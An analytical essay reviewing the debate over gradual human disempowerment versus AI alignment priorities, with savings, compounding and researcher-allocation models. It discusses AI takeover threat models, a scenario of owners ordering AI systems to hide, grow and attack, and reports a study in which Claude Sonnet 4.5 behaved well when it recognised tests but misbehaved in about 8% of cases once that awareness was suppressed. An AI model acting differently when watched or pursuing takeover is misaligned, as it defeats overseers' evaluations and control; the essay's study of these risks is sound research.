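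Another reply in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper was that people who listen to good advice will keep their influence and those who ignore it will lose theirs. If only 1% of people listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it would then stop falling, and the listeners could help others to listen. This argument works better for private wealth than for agreements that need nearly everyone to take part. If half the decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty against weakening human oversight and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues. Similarly, if half the officials in a pandemic ask how to make testing legal and the other half ask how to follow the existing rules to the letter, testing may well remain illegal.

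### Time to use the advice

Krueger thought that even people who wanted to use good advice might not be able to. Once software could simulate a meeting in seconds, he thought, an organization whose people took hours or weeks to reach a thoughtful decision could not survive. Leaders who refused to hand decisions over to software would lose their positions to others who felt powerful while handing over more and more. He saw the present race between AI companies, and between countries, as an early example.

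Greenblatt replied that he didn't expect humans to make all the decisions. A capable AI that is truly aligned with its owner can act for that owner at full speed. Even people without such an AI could occasionally ask an ordinary one whether they were about to lose their power. Davidson similarly argued that he could stay competitive by letting his AI systems make as much money as possible without consulting him.

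This is a good answer to Krueger if people can leave the AI alone for long periods. It doesn't work for the system in Critch's boardroom, which needed regular correction to stay close to what the board wanted. How much speed matters therefore depends on how good the alignment is and on the "alignment tax", the extra cost or loss of performance that comes with using an aligned system. Greenblatt assumed that the tax would be minimal. One of the paper's authors, responding to Davidson, expected safer systems to perform much worse. In that case, competition would stop people from using a solution to alignment even though one existed.

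The same author thought leaders might knowingly give up power even without a technical fault. A leader could accept a deal such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over without restrictions. If enough leaders accepted, the rest might have to follow to stay influential. Davidson objected that this story still involved misalignment, because a leader with an aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented their interests. The author disagreed, because circumstances can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals however obedient their AI is.

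### Can people coordinate?

Duvenaud thinks races to the bottom would remain hard to avoid because competition happens on many levels at once. People might be fine if coordinating turned out to be easy, but if it was hard, they might knowingly race to the bottom anyway, however much truthful advice they received.

Kosoy had been more hopeful in 2021. She thought that people with aligned AI could ask it to design systems that cooperate better. She also thought that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw a small chance that the others would too. Davidson added that there were only a few leading states and large AI companies, and that they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He also thought truthful AI could help them reach agreements.

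Bargaining can still fail even when everyone would gain from a deal. One reply to Davidson noted that there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Davidson also described a verification problem in the part of his essay where he tried to argue the other side. Before one country's AI could trust another country's AI, it would need to inspect that AI's code and training data for hidden goals. The other country would refuse, because it couldn't trust the inspecting AI to keep what it learned secret.

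### Can people manage without coordinating?

Perhaps people with aligned AI don't need to coordinate. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they can copy any strategy open to others, and so keep roughly their present share of influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain symmetric games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

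Christiano (2019) applied the idea to unaligned AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Whatever such an AI did to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with comparable resources could do something similar and gain about as much. If the AI grew rich by investing in robot factories, people could have their own AI do the same. They would not need a treaty with the unaligned AI, or even with one another.

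Christiano discussed several ways the assumption could fail. One is that people want things other than influence over the future. Suppose that unaligned AI owns 1% of the world's resources and spends them all on gaining influence, while humans own the other 99% and spend only a tenth of it that way. The AI then accounts for about 9% of all spending on influence. Christiano saw this as a one-time loss, after which the people who care about the future can keep their share.

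Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, thought Christiano dismissed the problem too easily. If people would care much more about the long term after reflection, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the future's value. He also saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them and plans for what the user would ultimately want, especially when unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than "start a car company". The user would ask the AI to make money and make sure the user stayed in control of it. But he conceded that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and he thought this belonged on his list of failures.

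Greenblatt argued in 2025 that none of the objections to the assumption seemed existential once everyone had an extremely capable aligned representative and protection against weapons such as engineered diseases. He was willing to accept some very bad outcomes, in which power was extremely unequal and most of the biosphere was destroyed, but humans survived and some of them remained in control.

### How quickly would careful people lose ground?

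Suppose some people or AI systems care only about growth and reinvest almost everything, while others spend part of their income on living well. Those who spend more will fall behind. In the 2021 debate, Christiano illustrated how fast this would happen with the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He said that person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

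A simple model gives a smaller loss. It assumes that everyone earns the same return and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. When the economy grows by a factor of G, the share of a person who saves a fraction s is multiplied by G^(s/0.99 − 1). For the 95% saver, this is 10,000 to the power of about −0.04, or 0.69, so the loss is closer to a third than a half. The share would not halve until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

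Christiano may have been rounding or using a different model. If people spend 5% or 1% of their total wealth each time it doubles, instead of a fraction of their income, the careful saver ends up with about 57% of the original share. Either way, the result supports his point that small differences in saving take effect slowly.

Large differences are another matter. The table uses the income model, with the rest of the economy still saving 99%.

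| Fraction of income saved | Growth in the saver's wealth | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

When Christiano wrote, he put the world's savings rate at about 25%. People who kept to that rate in this model would become ten times richer and still lose nearly all of their influence over the economy. To keep that influence, they would have to save much more of their income. Christiano thought they could, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small fraction of such a rapidly growing income.

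The model assumes secure property, equal investment skill, no wars and no taxes. Leaving out taxes makes the careful saver's position look worse than it would be. Christiano noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect moves in the other direction. Leaving out wars makes the position look better, since a war can take someone's property much faster than a gap in savings rates can. The calculation also covers only people who have capital to invest, so it doesn't apply to someone who lives on wages and loses them.

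### Can small faults accumulate?

Critch thought it dangerous to treat alignment as something that a system either has or lacks, because a value very close to 1 can behave differently from 1 when multiplied repeatedly. In his calculation, 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10^−44. The result falls below a half after about 7,000 multiplications.

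This assumes a chain in which each step inherits the previous step's losses, each step loses the same fraction, and nobody corrects the result. That might describe a long series of AI systems, each designing its successor without supervision. But if a million separate systems each serve their owners 99.99% well, the losses don't compound, and the average is still 99.99%.

Correction greatly reduces the loss. If each step still loses 0.01% of the remaining alignment, but someone also repairs 1% of the total shortfall, alignment settles at about 99%, however many steps follow. Critch's result therefore depends less on whether the first system is perfect than on whether people keep finding and fixing its faults.

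He doubted that systems with good but imperfect alignment would naturally become perfectly aligned. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, was more optimistic. Millions of superintelligent systems could work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, and a decently aligned group of them would improve the alignment of its successors. If they were too misaligned to do this, the danger might be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson thought humans would probably notice systems that didn't sabotage the work but weren't motivated to help with it either, though he wasn't sure.

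In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents trained known faults out of a model better than experienced human researchers did. This is some evidence for Davidson's view, but the agents had public benchmarks that showed them what was wrong. In Critch's story, the fault is a gradual change in what the company does for its owners, and the board has stopped looking.

Neither calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody has a unit of alignment that can be multiplied this way, and the 95% saver is a hypothetical person in a peaceful world with perfect property rights.

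### If some people keep power, who are they?

Davidson spent a couple of days on the gradual disempowerment paper and published rough notes. He concluded that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among humans. He could imagine everyone losing power after researchers had solved alignment, but guessed, without giving a calculation, that this was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

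His economic argument is that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, companies could make so many copies of them that their pay would fall to little more than the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to humans. As long as humans have most of the money, he argued, they will also decide which culture AI produces, because they are the customers.

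Kulveit replied that people who own capital would depend on the state as much as people living on taxes from AI profits. Property rights seem solid in Britain and the United States, but only because the state enforces them. Another participant said that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Kulveit also denied that customers control culture, since culture largely determines what customers want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence some of the richest people in the world.

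Davidson accepted the paper's argument about states that no longer need their citizens' labour, and agreed that ordinary people could lose power to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. This could happen without a coup, as elites let markets, competition and cultural change take their course. But he couldn't see how "Trump, Xi and lab CEOs" would in turn lose their own power if they had truthful AI to warn them.

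If he is right, gradual disempowerment is less of a separate problem than Kulveit and colleagues believe, but alignment would not necessarily solve the structural problems. Power concentration that arises through markets, without anyone planning it, is itself structural under the definition Shah and colleagues use. Aligned AI might even make that concentration more stable by giving the people at the top an accurate picture of threats to their position. Davidson and Greenblatt both take power concentration seriously, and Greenblatt thought it called for quite different remedies from those Kulveit and colleagues seemed to have in mind.

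Davidson also considered one version distinct and worth some attention. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned, and competition makes people use them anyway. In an extreme case, each AI gives its owner a tiny benefit and puts more than 99% of the resources towards its own aims. People adopt ideologies that justify this, such as the belief that it's fine for AI to replace humanity. Better alignment would help, but only if people chose to use it.

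### What the two sides agree on, and what divides them

Both sides see some value in alignment research. Critch said that better alignment and better cooperation were complementary, and that he wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change subjects. He wanted more of the people entering the field to work on cooperation. Christiano did not claim that alignment was the most important thing to work on. Both accepted that competition could lead people to use systems they shouldn't trust. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* said he was interested in such disempowerment partly because he thought it made an AI takeover more likely. The two sides disagreed about which kind of research an additional person should do. That choice also depends on whether structural work can wait and whether technical researchers are the right people for it.

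Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit used it for an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thought gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems. If the word meant an AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agreed that the convincing versions of his argument would require misalignment. Davidson accepted the modest definition for the sake of the discussion and was still much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. So the two of them also disagree about the world, mainly on these points:

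- **Who controls institutions.** Davidson sees dozens of people who run the leading states and companies and can change direction if they learn that they are in danger. Kulveit sees leaders who mostly serve the organizations they nominally command.
- **The alignment tax.** Greenblatt's argument assumes that aligned AI costs little extra. If it is much slower or less capable, competition can push people towards misaligned systems even when better ones exist.
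- **How many people have to cooperate.** Greenblatt needs only some humans to protect their own power. A treaty to stop a race needs nearly every important participant, including the unwise ones.
- **Which losses count.** Greenblatt and Davidson mostly ask whether all humans could lose power. For someone who expects to be outside the elite, it matters just as much whether most of them could.

Future systems will provide direct evidence about the alignment tax, since developers can compare the cost and performance of safer and less safe versions. The question about institutions is harder to test, because the leaders who can change an organization's direction may be the ones who never try. One reader of Kulveit and colleagues asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that starts in today's world and ends with AI systems holding power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.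 Davidson gave the most detailed answer in these debates when he tried to argue the other side, and he ended up thinking the story was coherent but unlikely.

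## Even if alignment is not enough, should it come first?

A researcher can accept that structural risk would remain after alignment is solved and still think alignment should come first. An AI takeover might happen within a few years and would probably be permanent, while slower harms would leave people time to respond, perhaps with help from aligned AI. These are good reasons for most of the field to work on alignment, but weaker reasons for nearly all of it to do so, since some structural problems will arise before aligned AI exists and companies already pay for much alignment research.

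### How soon could a takeover happen?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and that a US president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. As Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano called this "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

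In an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of a takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, companies would build superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within that year. He thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping such systems under control.

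Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, said in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Reed (2026), he thought the companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody had compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI surpassed human level.

These are personal judgments about an unprecedented event. But the argument from urgency would still work with a lower figure than Christiano's. If his 50% estimate is ten times too high, there is still a 5% risk of permanently losing control by late 2029, and that would justify a large alignment field.

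But his warning also supports some structural work. Christiano expects companies to find it hard to slow down, partly because their security is poor. If one of them held back a dangerous system, a rival could steal the system or the techniques behind it. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect both. Better training methods would not by themselves get rival companies and countries to slow down together, so if alignment has to be solved within three years, this coordination problem does too.

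### Can slower harms wait?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gave several reasons for leaving work on the problem until later. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop, and the systems or people behind it will resist attempts to stop it. Gradual disempowerment, as he understands it, involves AI systems that serve people imperfectly but don't sabotage them. People could watch the problem develop, learn much more about it, and use powerful AI to work on it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to act.

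A participant in the debate over Kulveit and colleagues' paper offered a different argument for waiting. Suppose a small group in 1990 had foreseen the democratic backsliding and fake news of 2020, and had $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation. People in 2020 could see these problems and still couldn't solve them, so the group in 1990 would probably have failed too. The participant wasn't sure the argument was right. But a modest reform might have been easier to pass in 1990, when there were no large social media companies to lobby against it, if anyone had known which reform to propose.

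Davidson's argument requires people to notice the harm while they can still reverse it. Noticing can be slow. The study of Freelancer.com's letter-writing tool appeared about two years after the tool did, even though it covered a single market with detailed data. It would be much harder to measure whether a ministry had become less responsive to citizens.

Such delays matter more if change is fast. "Gradual" here means slower than a sudden takeover, and the process could still take only a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Institutions would then have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. In the abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, they warn of a rapid series of important decisions that would be hard to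 reverse, with challenges including AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space.

Waiting is therefore safer for some structural problems than for others. An online job market can probably recover from a bad feature. A country would have more trouble getting rid of an automated police force, because the government that owned it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse orders.

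### Could aligned AI do the structural work?

Ryan Greenblatt would leave much of the research to future AI. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers how to protect people once governments and companies no longer need their labour. Greenblatt thinks the general question of how to keep a civilization serving its people is relatively hard, and that AI advisers aligned with individuals could study it as needed, with many people pooling money to fund the work. He focuses on misalignment because he thinks it is pretty likely to disempower all humans. He still proposes some measures to start on now, such as requiring AI companies to let outside firms adapt their models to individual users.

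Kulveit objects to this kind of plan because the institutions that build superhuman AI will have changed before the advisers arrive. Powerful companies and governments, not individuals, will build it, and by then they will already have adopted weaker AI. They will depend less on people as a result, and what they gain by serving people will have changed. So when they decide whom superhuman AI should serve, they may care less about the public than today's institutions do.

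Kulveit was also tempted to mock a plan that keeps humans in control by having them do exactly what AI systems tell them. He admitted that this description was a strawman, and that better cognition might solve the problem. He agreed that the risk of a rapid loss of control was real and unacceptably high, and that gradual disempowerment mattered most in worlds where a rapid loss of control didn't happen first.

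Kulveit's objection to delegation is stronger the longer weaker AI has to change institutions. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, weaker AI will have had little time to do so, which weakens the objection and strengthens the case for urgency. On a longer timeline, it matters which AI abilities arrive first. One critic of Greenblatt argued that personal AI advisers couldn't help ordinary people outmanoeuvre the staff of governments and large corporations until AI was so capable that most people had already lost their leverage. Greenblatt was unsure whether good advisers would arrive before much of the disempowerment had happened.

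The advice might also be poor. Another reader of Greenblatt's proposals doubted that AI systems would do genuine work on social questions just because developers had learned to raise their scores on machine-learning tests. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch had already called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions about collective decision-making to future AI, because he thought people would become less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. A government that asks an AI how to reform its constitution, for example, needs a few people who can tell whether a plausible answer is sound. This is a good reason to do some structural research now, even for someone who expects AI to do most of it later.

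MacAskill and Moorhouse think that in many cases it makes sense to align superintelligence first and then rely on it to solve other problems. AlgorithmWatch, which quotes this passage in its *Position Paper*, also mentions a similar hope that AI will make fusion power viable and environmental problems will then resolve themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some challenges will come before aligned superintelligence does, and they count agreements to share power among the solutions that people can't simply leave to it. An AI can invent a reactor whenever it becomes capable enough, but rival leaders have the most reason to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, and superintelligence may remove that uncertainty.

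### If alignment fails, is structural work wasted?

If misaligned AI takes over, laws meant to keep the economy responsive to people will probably be useless. But alignment research also loses much of its value if most people lose their power even though AI systems are aligned.

Suppose that a good outcome requires people to avoid an AI takeover and then handle the structural problems. Let A be the probability that they do the first, and S the probability that they then do the second. The probability of a good outcome is A × S. Raising A by one percentage point increases this probability by S percentage points, and raising S by one point increases it by A points. The same improvement therefore helps more on the problem people are less likely to solve.

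The table compares two sets of assumptions. In the first, there is a 50% chance of takeover, and I simply assumed a 90% chance of handling what follows. The second comes from Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems and die out, and a further 50% chance that humanity would survive this stage but gradually cede control and die out later. That leaves a 65% chance of surviving the first stage and a 15% chance of surviving both, so S is 15/65, or 23%.

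| Assumptions | A | S | Gain from one more point of A | Gain from one more point of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, structural success likely | 50% | 90% | 0.90 points | 0.50 points |
| Critch's estimates | 65% | 23% | 0.23 points | 0.65 points |

In the first row, the risk of wasted effort halves the value of structural progress. That reduction is small compared with the difference in how many people work on the two problems. In the second row, alignment progress loses more of its value than structural progress does.

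Critch's 50% is far above what Davidson would accept. It depends on his expectation that between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate an economy that has no use for humans, and will gain power by doing so until AI replaces them too. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, some of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. These conversations are evidence about some AI developers, but they don't show that this minority would prevail over everyone else.

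### Do companies already have enough reason to work on alignment?

An AI company can't easily sell a product that ignores its customers. In 2020 Critch argued that this commercial pressure would draw researchers into parts of alignment whether or not anyone was worried about extinction. He scored research areas out of ten for how much new contributions would help prevent an existential catastrophe and for how neglected the areas were, and called the scores entirely subjective. A selection shows the pattern:

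| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (coping with changed conditions) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents that interact) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
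| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Preference learning fits Critch's argument best, because advertisers have always needed to know what customers want and companies now routinely train chatbots on human feedback. Critch even thought that progress in alignment could do harm by bringing powerful systems into use sooner and leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

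But the scores don't divide neatly between alignment and structural work. Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to no longer be neglected by 2030, because it gives learning algorithms useful material to train on. He thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of interacting machines. He expected agent foundations, which includes the theory of a single agent, to remain the most neglected area in the table. Commercial pressure seems to favor research that companies can use, and it leaves gaps in alignment research too.

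Christiano found a tension between this argument and Critch's story of the production web, in which companies choose less well-aligned systems because they are more capable. If companies would really do that, their commercial incentives for alignment are too weak, and research that made alignment easier would change their choices. Critch replied that companies want reliability only up to the point where it gives a system's owners a competitive advantage, which might fall well short of what humanity needs to survive. That reply makes his position consistent, but it means companies would leave important safety work undone.

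Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, also disagreed with Critch about which risks were larger. He guessed that an extra technical researcher would usually do more good working on single-single alignment, but he thought the researcher's interest in the subject mattered more.

Commercial pressure is probably weakest where a takeover is most likely to begin. Customers notice when a writing tool ignores their instructions, but they wouldn't notice the danger in a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, so its developer might not lose any sales. Six years of commercial incentives since Critch's essay had evidently not reassured Christiano. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident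 is most likely reason you will die*).

By 2024, Critch considered loss of control "much more imminent but also much less neglected" than when he began worrying about it. He still spent one to one and a half working days a week on it. He put most of his effort into a healthcare company, hoping that industries that serve humans would have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and well.

### Four possible situations

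Much of this disagreement comes down to whether alignment is hard, and whether structural problems correct themselves. Here "correct themselves" means that people deal with them through ordinary markets and politics, without much specialist research. The possible combinations call for different priorities:

| | Structural problems correct themselves | Structural problems persist |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is hard** | Put nearly all technical effort into alignment | Work on both, and try to slow AI development |
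| **Alignment is easy** | Send extra researchers to other risks, such as misuse | Move researchers to structural problems |

Davidson's advice to wait makes the most sense if alignment is hard and structural problems correct themselves. In that case, every researcher who leaves alignment makes the main danger worse and does little good elsewhere.

If alignment is hard and structural problems persist, most researchers should still work first on misalignment, because that danger comes sooner. But the two problems interfere with each other, since competition gives companies a reason to skip safety work. One participant in the debate over Kulveit and colleagues' paper warned against treating them as problems that come one after the other. People who want their own country to win the race to build powerful AI are already making alignment harder.

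If alignment is easy and structural problems correct themselves, an extra researcher adds little by working on either. Misuse and deliberate power grabs would still need attention.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how things could go wrong if alignment is easy and structural problems persist. Developers build AI that follows orders, and more and more people acquire systems that can improve themselves. Any owner could tell a system to hide, grow stronger and attack, and whoever attacks first probably wins. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the others do, although all would be better off at peace. Nobody gets a second round to punish the attacker. One owner's restraint doesn't help, because another can still attack. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, which has held so far but with only nine participants. Its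 author was no longer sure about continuing to help with alignment without first working out these consequences, and later concluded that a handful of governments might manage the danger for a time.

Christiano's and Irving's doubts suggest that alignment is hard. The evidence on structural problems is more mixed, since people coordinated to protect the ozone layer but have done much worse on climate change. The field should therefore put most of its effort into alignment and keep some structural researchers in case structural problems persist. Training people and finding good questions takes years, so a field that waits until it knows whether those problems will persist may start too late.

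### What would one more researcher add?

We can roughly estimate the value of adding one researcher to each problem as *pt/n*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *t* is the tractability of the research and *n* is the number of people already working on it. Dividing by *n* makes sense if every doubling of the workforce produces the same amount of progress, because each new person then adds less as the field grows.

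Davidson guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. In the 2025 headcount, there were about 26 technical researchers on other subjects for each one working on subjects near structural risk. If the two kinds of research are equally tractable, an extra structural researcher is worth 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 times as much as an extra alignment researcher. If structural research is five times less tractable, the ratio falls to 0.52, and an extra alignment researcher is worth about 1.9 times as much as an extra structural one.

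By the same rule, the best division of the whole field is in proportion to each problem's *p* × *t*. The table adds Critch's probabilities of 50% and 35% for comparison.

| Assumptions | Value of an extra structural researcher, relative to alignment | Best structural share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's guess, equal tractability | 2.6 | 9% |
| Davidson's guess, structural work five times less tractable | 0.52 | 2% |
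| Critch's estimates, equal tractability | 37 | 59% |
| Critch's estimates, structural work five times less tractable | 7.4 | 22% |

Under the first row, about 56 of the 620 people at active organizations would work on structural risk, compared with 23 now. More than 90% of the field would still work on other things. So someone can believe both that alignment should come first and that the next few researchers should choose structural risk.

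The calculation is very crude. Davidson's guess is rough, and it is unclear whether he was comparing total disempowerment with each of the other dangers or with both together. The calculation also leaves out power concentration, which some structural research might help to prevent, and counting that benefit would favour structural work. But 37 suitable people among the 489 policy and governance staff would be enough to cancel structural work's 2.6-to-1 advantage. A gentler penalty for crowding could also favour alignment. If value falls with the square root of the workforce, alignment comes out ahead by about 2 to 1 even at equal tractability. The formula also leaves out timing and assumes that the same person would be equally good at either job.

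If we accept Critch's estimates, structural research deserves the next researcher unless it is at least 37 times less tractable than alignment research. If we instead accept Davidson's guess and the headcount, structural research has to be at least 38% as tractable as alignment research, and nobody has measured whether it is.

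## Are structural problems too vague to research?

Structural problems are harder to research than misalignment in today's models, mainly because nobody can run repeated experiments on a whole society. That is a good reason for someone who likes experiments to choose alignment, but a weaker reason for the field to neglect structural risk. Alignment researchers can't experiment on systems far beyond human ability either, and a few recent studies have produced quick, clear results on parts of the structural problem.

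### How a feedback loop works

In research, a feedback loop is a quick and reliable way to learn whether a solution works. Empirical researchers like problems with a defined target, a cheap experiment that could prove them wrong, and a method they can improve with each attempt.

Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had all of this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens with them as an example. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had mostly become better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action whenever it noticed one.

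Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition. They used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to its awareness of being tested. When they repeated the tests with this vector subtracted from the model's activity, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

The team measured how often the model misbehaved on a fixed set of tests. The experiment was easy to run because the same model could take the same tests with and without the vector subtracted. If the rate of misbehaviour had stayed at 0%, the team would have had no evidence that the vector worked. They could also compare the vector with sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool that splits a model's activity into separate features, which did no better. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, so researchers have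 to check that the extra misbehaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test.

The DeepMind team had worked without such a loop for much of 2024, when it judged sparse autoencoders largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. The team learned much more by testing a prediction that classifiers built with autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better. The prediction was mostly false, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

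### Trying the same thing with a state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which no longer needs its citizens' labour and taxes will gradually stop serving them. The ideal test would be to automate the army, police and civil service in a random 50 of 100 similar countries, then compare how the two groups treated their citizens 20 years later.

Researchers cannot choose which countries automate, so they would have to observe countries that automate by choice. Rich and well-governed countries might automate first, and then automation would appear to be good for citizens even if it was slowly harming them. The countries would also influence one another. A government that kept human officials would still have to compete with automated rivals, so it would not be a true control group.

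Feedback on structural reforms is also slow. The DeepMind team aims to spend about two weeks on an exploratory project before checking whether it has led anywhere, which allows about 260 attempts in ten years. A country that elects its parliament every four years would complete two or three terms in that time. If the first reform failed, the researcher could not return the country to its earlier state before trying another.

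Some historical cases can serve as substitutes. Political scientists can compare oil-rich states, for example. But these states differ in many ways besides their oil, and none had machines that could replace their soldiers and tax inspectors.

The most serious difficulty in studying structural problems is that the evidence would arrive at the same time as the harm. If an alignment experiment shows that a model misbehaves, its developer can retrain it. But by the time there was clear evidence that an automated state had stopped responding to its citizens, they might have lost the power to change it.

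### What would count as losing influence?

Even with unlimited data, researchers would have to agree on what to measure. A government can provide free hospitals and generous pensions while giving people no say in how it rules. Someone who measures welfare would consider its citizens well served, and someone who measures political influence would not.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where humans have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. The scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed, so a society where everyone has lost some of it could score the same as one where a minority has kept nearly all of it. Deciding which kinds of influence matter also takes a value judgment.

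The simplest available measure is how much people use AI, but it can be misleading. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world in which AI writes everyone's code. Programmers there may have lost control of something important, or they may just be getting more done. The piece proposes combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI this way.

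Two other proposals try to measure power directly. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups that can settle a decision. They also want organizations to assess whether they could return decisions to people if necessary. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would combine several aspects of power into one indicator, but so far it is mainly a concept, and experts would still have to choose what goes into it.

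The term "gradual disempowerment" also causes confusion. Some people use it for the specific argument that Kulveit and colleagues made, and others use it for any slow loss of human power. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, objects that the term combines several scenarios, only some of which make sense. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept needs exploratory work and a formal definition even within military AI, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until humans had already given up their authority.

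Unclear terms do not always stop research, however. Larsen makes the same complaint about "scheming", which roughly means that an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. He thinks the term's meaning changes with the context. Alignment researchers study scheming anyway. They can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who haven't been told the goal can discover it.

### The argument for following the feedback

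The DeepMind team defends its approach by arguing that, in general, "research with feedback loops makes faster progress per unit effort than research without them". It would want such loops even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. It is sceptical of long-term bets with no way to check them, and writes that "basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark".

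To get feedback, the team uses "proxy tasks", which researchers can do now to see whether they should be getting closer to a larger goal. For example, suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 was a proxy for suppressing it in more capable future models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Nanda also stressed working on tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

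The team was writing about interpretability and did not discuss gradual disempowerment, but its rule also has implications for structural research. When the best available proxy tasks are very limited, the team usually recommends waiting until AI has advanced enough to provide better ones. Waiting works well for interpretability because each new model is a more realistic test subject. Structural researchers would also get better data by waiting, but some of it would come from institutions that had already changed.

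A reader of one of Kulveit's essays applied similar reasoning to structural risk. Kulveit had suggested psychological and professional reasons why people avoid the subject. The reader thought most people found structural threat models vaguer than others, which seemed "more obviously real and more shovel-ready". The reader considered avoiding the subject a mostly conscious choice that people would defend.

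The same reader asked for scenarios in as much detail as possible. If someone says the state will handle the problem, both sides should work out what the state might look like in five years. If someone says democracy will prevent it, both sides should work out what cheap cognitive labour does to a democracy. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI had faced the same demand. Their abstract arguments convinced few people, so they worked through the details and produced examples of failures. Kulveit and colleagues had used examples too, but the reader found them small and local, and wanted to see how the whole process might unfold.

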